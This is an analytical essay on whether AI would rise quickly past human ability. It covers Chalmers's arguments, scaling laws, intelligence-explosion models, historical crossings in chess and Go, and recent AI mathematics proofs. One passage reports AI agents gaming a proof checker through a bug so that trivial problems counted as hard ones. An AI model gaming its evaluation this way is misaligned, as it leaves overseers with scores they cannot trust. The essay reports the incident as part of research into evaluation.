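A human-level AI system would not have to fit through a birth canal or run on 20 watts. Freedom from these limits does not by itself produce general intelligence, since pocket calculators are also free of them. The arguments from evolution and physics therefore also depend on the premise that developers who had built a human-level system could make it exceed human ability with little extra work.

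### Extending the method that worked

Chalmers (2010) gave the best-known defence of this premise in *The Singularity*. He calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent systems. His argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
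3. Extending it will produce a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
4. Therefore superhuman AI will follow soon after human-level AI, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be an unreasonable guess. Steps 2 and 3 follow from his definition, so the argument depends on step 1.

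Not every method is extendible. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which copies a brain in software neuron by neuron, has a similar limit, because once the copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects that engineers could still run emulated brains faster, modify them or learn from them how to build something better. He thinks machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, the method that best fits his argument.

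The argument would also fail if humans were at a peak of intelligence, or if our ability to create intelligence stopped exactly at our level. Chalmers finds both unlikely. Minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, so some small change should improve on ours. Designers, unlike evolution, can also jump to a very different design.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this step doesn't require unlimited extension, because "small finite extendibility is enough".

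The minimum extension needed depends on how widely human intelligence varies. Chalmers starts with a system as intelligent as an average person and ends with one more intelligent than anybody, so the method has to cover the distance from the average person to the most intelligent. By including the word "easily" in his definition, Chalmers also assumes much of what sceptics doubt. A method can keep improving for decades and then reach its limit. Aircraft designers made propeller planes faster until the tips of the blades approached the speed of sound, and to go much faster they needed jets. If developers reach human level only by using up the last good training data and the most chips anyone can afford, that method may not take them further.

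### What a machine can have more of

Machines differ from brains in several ways that developers could exploit once AI reaches human level. The table combines figures from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) with Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages.

| Difference | Human brain | Machine | Most direct benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 10¹¹ neurons, inside a skull | can fill a warehouse | possibly better thinking |
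| Switching speed | a few hundred pulses per second at most | about 2 billion cycles per second | faster thinking |
| Signal speed | a few hundred metres per second at most | up to 300 million metres per second | faster thinking |
| Memory | a handful of items in mind at once | can take in several books within seconds | possibly better thinking |
| Copying | impossible | exact, including everything learned | more thinking |
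| Pooling of experience | through speech and writing | direct sharing of what each copy learns | more knowledge |
| Editing | very limited | developers can change any part and test the result | possibly better thinking |

The figures for speed are the most striking and the easiest to misread. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, derives MIRI's figure of thinking 10,000 times faster than people. Given the ten-million-fold advantage of transistors in switching speed, a machine that needed 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural pulse could still run

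10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

times faster than a brain. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what is physically possible and not as a forecast. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and it assumes circuits wired for the purpose. General-purpose chips also have to fetch data from memory. As Cannell calculated for graphics chips, it is easier to get more minds from such hardware than faster ones.

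Unlike a human mind, an AI can be copied. A company with one AI researcher can start another as soon as it has a free computer, whereas a university needs years to train another human researcher. Genewein and colleagues use this to answer the worry that research gets harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Without the growth from higher spending, that would take just under two years.

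However, eighteen identical researchers may be worth much less than eighteen different ones. Human organisations benefit from dividing up the work and from combining people's different knowledge. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of copies, perhaps with different instructions, can gain from the second.

Copies of an AI system could do different work and then pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each spent a day on different tasks, developers could average the resulting changes to their networks. In principle, each copy would gain nearly three years of experience in a day. But a record of someone else's actions doesn't always teach a system how to act, because it may not show why the actions worked. The leading models also stop learning once training ends, so for now most pooling happens when developers train the next model.

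Copying, speed and pooling would give more human-quality thinking, or the same thinking sooner. Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. But he suggests that a being able to do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

A fast thinker can also use the extra time to consider more options, which sometimes produces a better answer. AI developers already make use of this by letting models reason for longer before they respond. According to Genewein and colleagues, however, the gains level off fairly quickly in current models. They doubt that extra thinking time alone would take a human-level system to superintelligence.

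A machine with a larger network, a larger working memory and a design that can be edited might have thoughts that no human could have at any speed. A person who can hold only a few ideas in mind may never notice a connection among fifty. But Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people form deep and general concepts partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that bottleneck might not need such concepts and so might never develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

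### What more compute buys

For size, at least, there are measurements. When researchers increase a language model's size, its training data and its training compute together, its errors in predicting text fall in a regular way. These regularities are called scaling laws, and they usually take the form of a power law:

error = k × C⁻ᵃ

where C is the training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then reduces the error by about 11 percent, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. At tenfold growth a year, that would take six years.

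These are steeply diminishing returns in prediction error, which is not the same as ability. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so a small drop in the average error could mean that the model has learned to follow a difficult argument. Whether returns diminish can also depend on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. If a program gained 400 rating points from every tenfold increase in compute, each additional unit of compute would add less to its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent would grow tenfold each time, in proportion to the compute.

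Scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models well, but they have failed in some settings. Their success supports Chalmers's first premise up to a point, because developers have a method they can extend by using larger models, more data and more computation. The laws don't show where typical human ability lies on the curve, or how far beyond it the best human is.

### A threefold increase

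If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of F is log₁₀(F) years. For a threefold increase this gives

log₁₀(3) ≈ 0.48 years,

or a little under six months. The yearly factor of ten includes a factor of three for better algorithms, which is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Putting that range in place of the factor of three, a threefold increase would take between two and a half and ten months.

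The algorithmic part may also depend on the hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as models get bigger. Most of the gains up to 2023 came from two such changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If developers stopped buying more chips, algorithmic progress might therefore slow too.

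Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. A brain's size corresponds to the size of a model, not to the compute used to train it. The standard recipe for training, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases the data in proportion to the model, so a model three times as large learns from three times as much data and requires nine times as much compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of research by Tom Davidson, rounds this to ten. If training compute triples every six months, AI could repeat the step from apes to humans in about a year.

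Davidson's comparison also favours machines in one respect. Humans spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do, while a model three times larger gets three times the data. He suggests that tripling a model's size might therefore improve it more than the step from chimpanzee to human improved the brain. But evolution also reorganised the brain during that step, and people acquired culture. Nobody knows how much a chimpanzee would gain from a brain three times as large with no other change, so the equivalent gain for a model is also unknown.

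Davidson also estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do nearly all of them. His best guess, in a report for Coefficient Giving, is about four orders of magnitude. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives a plausible range of one to nine orders of magnitude, which would take one to nine years if effective compute grew tenfold each year. Most of the gap between these two levels of AI lies below the level of a skilled human, so this is not an estimate of the step to superhuman AI.

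The same essay uses brain size and neuron number to estimate that less and more able people differ by less than one order of magnitude, a gap AI would cross in less than a year at its current rate of growth. But brain volume accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ, so a comparison based on it was bound to make the human range look narrow. The estimate from test scores, nearly two orders of magnitude, also rests on weak assumptions. By either estimate, AI could cross the human range in a couple of years or less if current growth continued, but neither is reliable enough to rule out a much longer time.

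### Whether imitation stops at the human level

The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts human writing. A model that predicted it perfectly could write exactly as people do, which might suggest that more training should bring AI closer to human ability but never beyond it.

Even a model trained only to predict human text isn't strictly limited to human-level intelligence. Some scientific papers report results that surprised the researchers, and predicting those results would take more knowledge than the researchers had before the experiment. A model can also combine what millions of people have written. But these arguments show only that a perfect predictor would be superhuman, and real models are far from perfect.

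Developers' more practical answer is to train systems on success as well as imitation. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
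2. The program uses these suggestions to search ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network first suggested.
3. After many games, the developers' training procedure adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won.
4. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go without human games to imitate or changes to its basic design. Language models can improve in a similar way. A model can produce many solutions to a problem, a checker can pick out the correct ones, and developers can train the next model on those. This also supplies new training data, which would help because high-quality human text may run out later this decade. Training on unfiltered AI output, however, can make models worse.

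Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won. Similarly, software can check mathematical proofs, and programmers can test code. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and that progress may level off on tasks without such answers. No program can quickly check whether a theory of history is right or a business strategy is wise. In such fields people have to judge the answers, and they may not recognise one better than their own.

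Even automatic checkers can give misleading results. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and tried to alert the organisers. The more effort a system puts into raising its score, the more likely it is to find such flaws, so developers who want superhuman ability need ways to judge performance that remain reliable above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it unsolved.

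AI systems trained partly on human text have proved theorems that no human could prove, so the simple version of the imitation objection is no longer tenable. A subtler version is still possible. Genewein and colleagues call it the abstraction barrier. This hypothesis, proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, is that current systems can recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The new proofs don't refute it, because they answer questions that people had already posed in terms that people had mostly invented.

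Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, since it would have no calculus and no concept of electromagnetism. That seems right, but no person of that time could have done so either. General relativity took many scientists more than two centuries, with the help of new instruments and experiments. A fairer test would let the model run experiments and build on its own results, and even then it would only have to do better than one person to count as superhuman.

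If the barrier is real, each AI system might stay near human level in originality, while large groups of systems could still achieve far more than any person. Systems might also overcome the barrier by learning from sensors and experiments, as people do. They would then have to wait for chemical reactions to finish and organisms to grow, so their progress would depend partly on how long experiments take.

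### AI that improves AI

Everything so far assumes that AI research continues at its present speed. But AI research is cognitive work, and human-level systems could do much of it. Good thought that his superhuman machine would also be better than people at designing machines, and could start an "intelligence explosion". This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

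The thesis could easily fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows a further gain of only 5 percent, which allows one of 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence could then keep increasing forever without rising more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks small differences in design ability often have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing built on the work of many others, and most people of comparable ability invented nothing so important, which weakens the example.

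Ord examines the mathematics in more detail. Many models assume that an AI system's capability A grows at the rate

k × Aʳ

where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth keeps speeding up, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. In one common version, A measures how efficiently AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, and

r = 1 + λ − β.

Here λ measures how well researchers' efforts add up when they work in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. As Ord notes, this is strictly a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence.

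Ord's main criticism is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, when a system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". However large each improvement is, capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely. A system might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a large model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades.

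Finite growth is enough for the short step from human-level to superhuman AI. Suppose the step takes about a hundredfold increase in effective compute, each generation of AI doubles effective compute, and the first generation takes 12 months. Seven generations are then enough, since 2⁷ is 128.

| How the generation time changes | Time for seven generations |
|---|---|
| Stays at 12 months | 7 years |
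| Halves each time until it reaches 3 months | 33 months |
| Halves each time without limit | just under 24 months |

With no lower limit on the time per generation, the model would complete infinitely many generations by the end of the second year. A three-month minimum rules that out but delays the hundredfold increase by only nine months. So even if critics are right that runaway growth is impossible, the step past human ability could still be short. Ord similarly points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

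Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that fully automated research could plausibly make software improve faster and faster, even with no added chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives such an explosion about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. At tenfold growth a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. These probabilities are informed guesses, because no one has yet observed fully automated research. Automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

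### Where the improvement could stop

Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might reach. The highest is the limit on what intelligence itself can do, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems. Below that is the most intelligence that the energy and matter of one solar system can support. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have lower limits. Training data may impose another, because it may lack information that nobody has written down. Progress might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the system that began the process.

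The physical limits lie so far above the brain that they could not stop AI near the human level. Only the limits of neural networks, of the training data and of the first system to do the research could do that, and these are the least well understood. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training, to reach even human-level AI. Developers may find those additions by gradually improving current methods, or they may need a quite different approach.

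A ceiling might also apply to only some abilities. Ord warns that effective compute could grow without limit while AI remained poor at tasks that no one knows how to score. Such a system might be far better at mathematics than any human but still a mediocre judge of people. It might still pose the dangers that concern MIRI, because success at AI research or at breaking into computers is comparatively easy to check.

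We may not be able to tell from early measurements which of these outcomes is coming, because growth that is speeding up can still reach a limit and slow growth can speed up later. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, so that outsiders can at least see whether the cycle is getting shorter.

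## How long machines have taken to pass through the human range

Machines have already overtaken people at some tasks. The dates when this happened are the most direct evidence of how long AI takes to go from ordinary human ability to surpassing the best humans, because they don't depend on a theory of brains or computing.

### How to time a crossing

A researcher picks one task and finds when machines first matched a beginner, matched a competent performer, and surpassed the best person. Progress would slow near human level if that level were a barrier, but the time between the last two dates will be short if machines tend to pass experts quickly.

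Chess suits this method because every serious player has an Elo rating. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, a program reached beginner level in 1957. About 49 years later, in 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has achieved (Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014). AI Impacts warns that the 1957 rating comes from a chart whose author gave no source.

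*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives an intermediate rating of 1631 for a home chess computer in 1984, a little better than an average player. By this measure, programs gained about 31 points a year up to 1984 and 58 a year from then until 2006. Stronger machines than the home computer existed in 1984, so 31 is too low and 58 too high. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, having gained 47 points a year since 2006. Even allowing for the error in the earlier rates, there is no clear sign of a barrier at the human level.

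The ratings also measure how far machines have passed the best human players. If human and machine ratings are comparable, the 2020 program's lead of 676 rating points over Carlsen's record means that it should score about 49 points for every one he scores at his peak.

AI Impacts uses ratings to date when chess programs overtook the best human players, because winning one short match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Many people would instead choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The date also depends on how much time players have. Early programs did best in fast games, which gave people little time to plan, so a machine could be superhuman at five minutes a game but not at five days a move.

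### The other case studies

AI Impacts (2020) timed several other tasks in the same way.

| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach the top human level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | at least 30 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
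| Detecting diabetic eye disease | started just below expert level in 1996 | 2016 | 20 years |

It also estimates that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

The dates for draughts come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a draughts program on television in 1956, and by 1962 it had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. Chinook was about as good as the best human, but not clearly better. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so programs can still get better at punishing mistakes, but none will ever beat a player who makes no mistakes. Tinsley was already close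 to perfect play, whereas chess programs have kept improving long after passing the best humans.

Machines passed through the human range fastest in image recognition, which also has the least data on human performance. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, the researchers and a few friends, whose scores ranged from 74 to 89 percent. Its trained level is the 94.9 percent scored by the better of two annotators who had practised the task. Programs beat the median of the five untrained people in 2012, with 84.7 percent, and the trained level in 2015, with 95.5 percent.

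Programs passed the best of the five people in about 2014. If we measure the crossing from then instead of from when they passed the median, it took roughly one year instead of three. But hardly anyone practises this task seriously. A person who had trained for it as long as a chess master trains for chess might have beaten the programs of 2015, which would make the crossing longer.

How long programs took to match specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, depends on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists on the share of diseased eyes they catch and the share of healthy eyes they clear. Specialists averaged 82 percent on the first measure and 95 percent on the second. A 1996 program scored 88.4 and 83.5 percent, so it already caught more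 disease than the specialists but raised over three times as many false alarms. In late 2016 a Google system scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent, about level with eight specialists. Johnson puts the interval at about ten years, but those dates are twenty years apart. Both figures cover only the last stretch below expert level, not the whole human range.

The choice of baseline matters in every field. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* argues that in many skills the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. If so, the time machines take to get from beginner to median would be a poor guide to the time they take from median to best. Often nobody has the data to check. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to time both intervals, but the attempt was largely abandoned, partly because some developers had tested their programs only against experts.

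### Why decades then may not mean decades now

The intervals also depend on how much effort and hardware went into each task. Hobbyists and small teams wrote most of the early Go programs, but Google DeepMind, which could use Google's computers, built the one that beat the world's top player. Thirty years of occasional work may amount to only a few years of work at today's level of AI funding.

Slower hardware growth in the past can make an old interval misleading in the same way. The home chess computer of 1984 ran at 4 megahertz, and the home computer whose chess program passed the human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 megahertz, a 300-fold increase in 21 years. If hardware per dollar and spending together grow 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI now, developers get 300 times as much computing power in a little over four years. Clock speed understates how much computers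 improved, and chess programmers also found better algorithms, so this comparison doesn't tell us how long chess would take today. But a forecaster who expects other abilities to take 49 years because chess did is assuming that resources will grow as slowly as they did then.

### Go from both ends

MIRI's main example of a fast passage through the human range is Go. It writes that in about a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The dates roughly match this account. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, a low-ranked professional, in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

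Programs took far longer to cross the whole human range in Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were beating human beginners by 1987 at the latest. That date is partly a guess, because early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. Programs then took at least thirty more years to reach the level of the best human.

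Critics of MIRI's essay say that it reports only the fast part of machines' passage through the human range. They point out that the Go example works only if "playing Go" means beating one of the thousand or so best players in the world, and that chess, essay writing and programming don't fit the pattern at all. One defender of the essay conceded that its language was exaggerated and suggested the weaker claim that once machines can compete with human professionals at a task, humans usually fall behind within a handful of years. That claim fits Go and image recognition well, but chess less well, because programs on home computers took more than two decades to go from an average player's rating to the best player's. The critics also consider a handful of years very different from an overnight leap.

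Both descriptions of Go are compatible with steady progress. Grace notes that the top ratings seem closer together than the lower ones. If professionals occupied a tenth of the whole scale, a program that crossed the scale at a constant pace in thirty years would pass through the professional range in three years. AlphaGo was faster than that, but the closer spacing of the top ratings explains part of the difference.

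MIRI's other example is a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to being better than any human in three days, without learning from human games. Its relative AlphaZero mastered chess within hours. The three days cover a single training run, in which AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself. It could learn from those games only because researchers had already found a method that worked, which took them thirty years.

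If developers reach human-level general intelligence with a method that can go further, as Chalmers expects, a longer training run might carry a system through the human range in weeks or months. If each stretch of the range needs a new idea, the history of Go research is a better guide to how long that will take.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but until recently machines were poor at finding proofs. In 2021 language models still got many word problems for schoolchildren wrong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level by solving all but the hardest of the six problems.

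The Putnam competition, for North American undergraduates, is harder still. The system AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the most recent contest, according to the news page of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In one earlier Putnam, a third of the entrants scored zero, and the top score was 100 out of 120.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score as 2 percent shortly before 2025 and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

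FrontierMath is now almost useless for timing progress, because a system that scores 94 percent can gain only 6 more points, however much it improves. Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, which raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. These corrections may account for some of the rise in 2026, but they cannot explain why AI systems then began to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

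*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months from May to November 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, in 372 papers by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results but expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas.

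On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after four checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

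1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several separate programs, written in different languages, checked the logic of every step.

Hardly anyone had expected this. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this importance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

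By the method used for chess, machines took roughly five years to go from a schoolchild's level in mathematics to the top of the human range. The last stretch, from an Olympiad gold medal to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, took only 16 months. That stretch is more striking because a gold medallist normally needs many more years of study to do original research, and no mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 167 years.

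### What the mathematicians contributed

These dates record what people and machines achieved together. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that humans gave OpenAI's systems both the problems and the history of work on them, and the systems then worked out the results. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that a rival solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

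Alpöge contributed much more to the Riemann proof than the question. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge writes that he had secretly planned since his student days to attempt the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He chose to combine two very different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the real situation most like that setting. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

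One of the ideas came from an older proof. In the 20th century mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof. His proof counts how many times certain functions reach zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline runs about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

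Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving Claude the problem without Alpöge. Claude also did much of the work at the end, so it is unclear how long AI will need such guidance.

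AI has not taken over the job of understanding the result either. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) notes that no human has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The mathematician Terence Tao wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI has overtaken humans at finding proofs for problems that people have already stated. The evidence is weaker for deciding which problems are worth solving, choosing an approach and explaining the answer, since people did much of that work.

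### Where progress has been slower

Even within mathematics, AI may stay much better at some kinds of work than at others. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested this in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an Epoch AI interview from when people still asked whether AI could ever solve a Millennium problem. AI has since done so, but Litt's view still fits the Riemann proof, in which Alpöge chose the approach and Claude was much faster than him at completing the proof.

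Long projects are harder to test than short ones. METR's stricter time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Todd reports that it reached three hours in April 2026, eight months earlier than most forecasters expected, and that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is more than nine doublings of three hours. At one doubling every eight months, the horizon would reach a working year in just over six years. It would take less time if progress kept speeding up, as it has since 2024.

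Forecasts of slow progress have not lasted long, though. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a mid-January prediction for software time horizons that already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, was harder to score than first assumed.

Robots have been slower. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that in twenty years robots had covered less than 1 percent of the distance to human skill at grasping and handling objects. The estimate is old, so it reflects slow progress in the early decades, not what robots can do now.

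As Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment either. Businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so this is only weak evidence about what the systems can do.

### From single tasks to general intelligence

In most of these cases, AI took decades to go from beginner to superhuman at a single task, but passed through the professional part of the range much faster. In recent years, AI has crossed the whole range more quickly. Machines stayed at the level of the best human for long only in draughts, where even perfect play is little better than the best human play.

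A general system has to be good at many tasks at once, so its crossing time isn't the average of the times for single tasks. Suppose general ability consisted of just four skills: chess, draughts, Go and recognising photographs. By the dates in the table, machines were at least beginners at all four from 2012 and at the top human level in all four by 2017. The general crossing would have taken five years, although three of the four skills each took at least thirty.

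The opposite result is also possible. If machines reach beginner level at a fifth skill, such as repairing a house, in 2030 and the top human level in 2060, the crossing for all five takes thirty years. In both cases, the length of the crossing depends on the last skills to reach each level. For general intelligence, these are the skills that machines are still worst at, and nobody yet knows how long machines will take to cross the human range in them.

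The human range may also be wider in chess than in general intelligence. Most of the distance from a chess rating of 800 to one of 2882 comes from practice, since beginners have hardly played, whereas typical adults and brilliant ones have both had decades of practice at reasoning about everyday life. AI Impacts mentions this as a reason why machines might cross the human range in general intelligence faster than they did in board games.

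AI Impacts also explains why the similarity of human brains doesn't settle how long machines will take to pass through the human range, despite Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot next to Einstein on a scale of intelligence. Every generation has new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability even if making a brain better were extremely hard. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, even though nobody can improve a machine by adding a random part. In an extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has nearly the same structure as a healthy one, but engineers who had built a machine at that level would not be close to building one that could think.

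Yudkowsky and Williams disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research itself. Williams thinks the skill might not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to mix superhuman and subhuman abilities. But if Yudkowsky is right about AI research, AI that is still worse than humans at some tasks could speed up the development of AI that is good at them.

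## Whether greater intelligence would achieve much more

An AI system could reason better than any human and still accomplish little that humans cannot. If people, with their tools and institutions, already do most of what intelligence can do, the extra computing that physics allows beyond the brain would bring little benefit. Arguments for this view appeal to different limits, each of which matters more for some tasks than others.

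### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from the computer science result that any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with pen and paper can work through any program too. Deutsch concludes that machines could differ from us only in speed and memory, and that people can extend both by using computers.

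The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how long "enough time" can be. A person who checked one of its 17 million lines every minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 140 years. A proof 7,000 times as long would take about a million years. A human could follow that proof in Deutsch's sense, but no one would live long enough to finish it.

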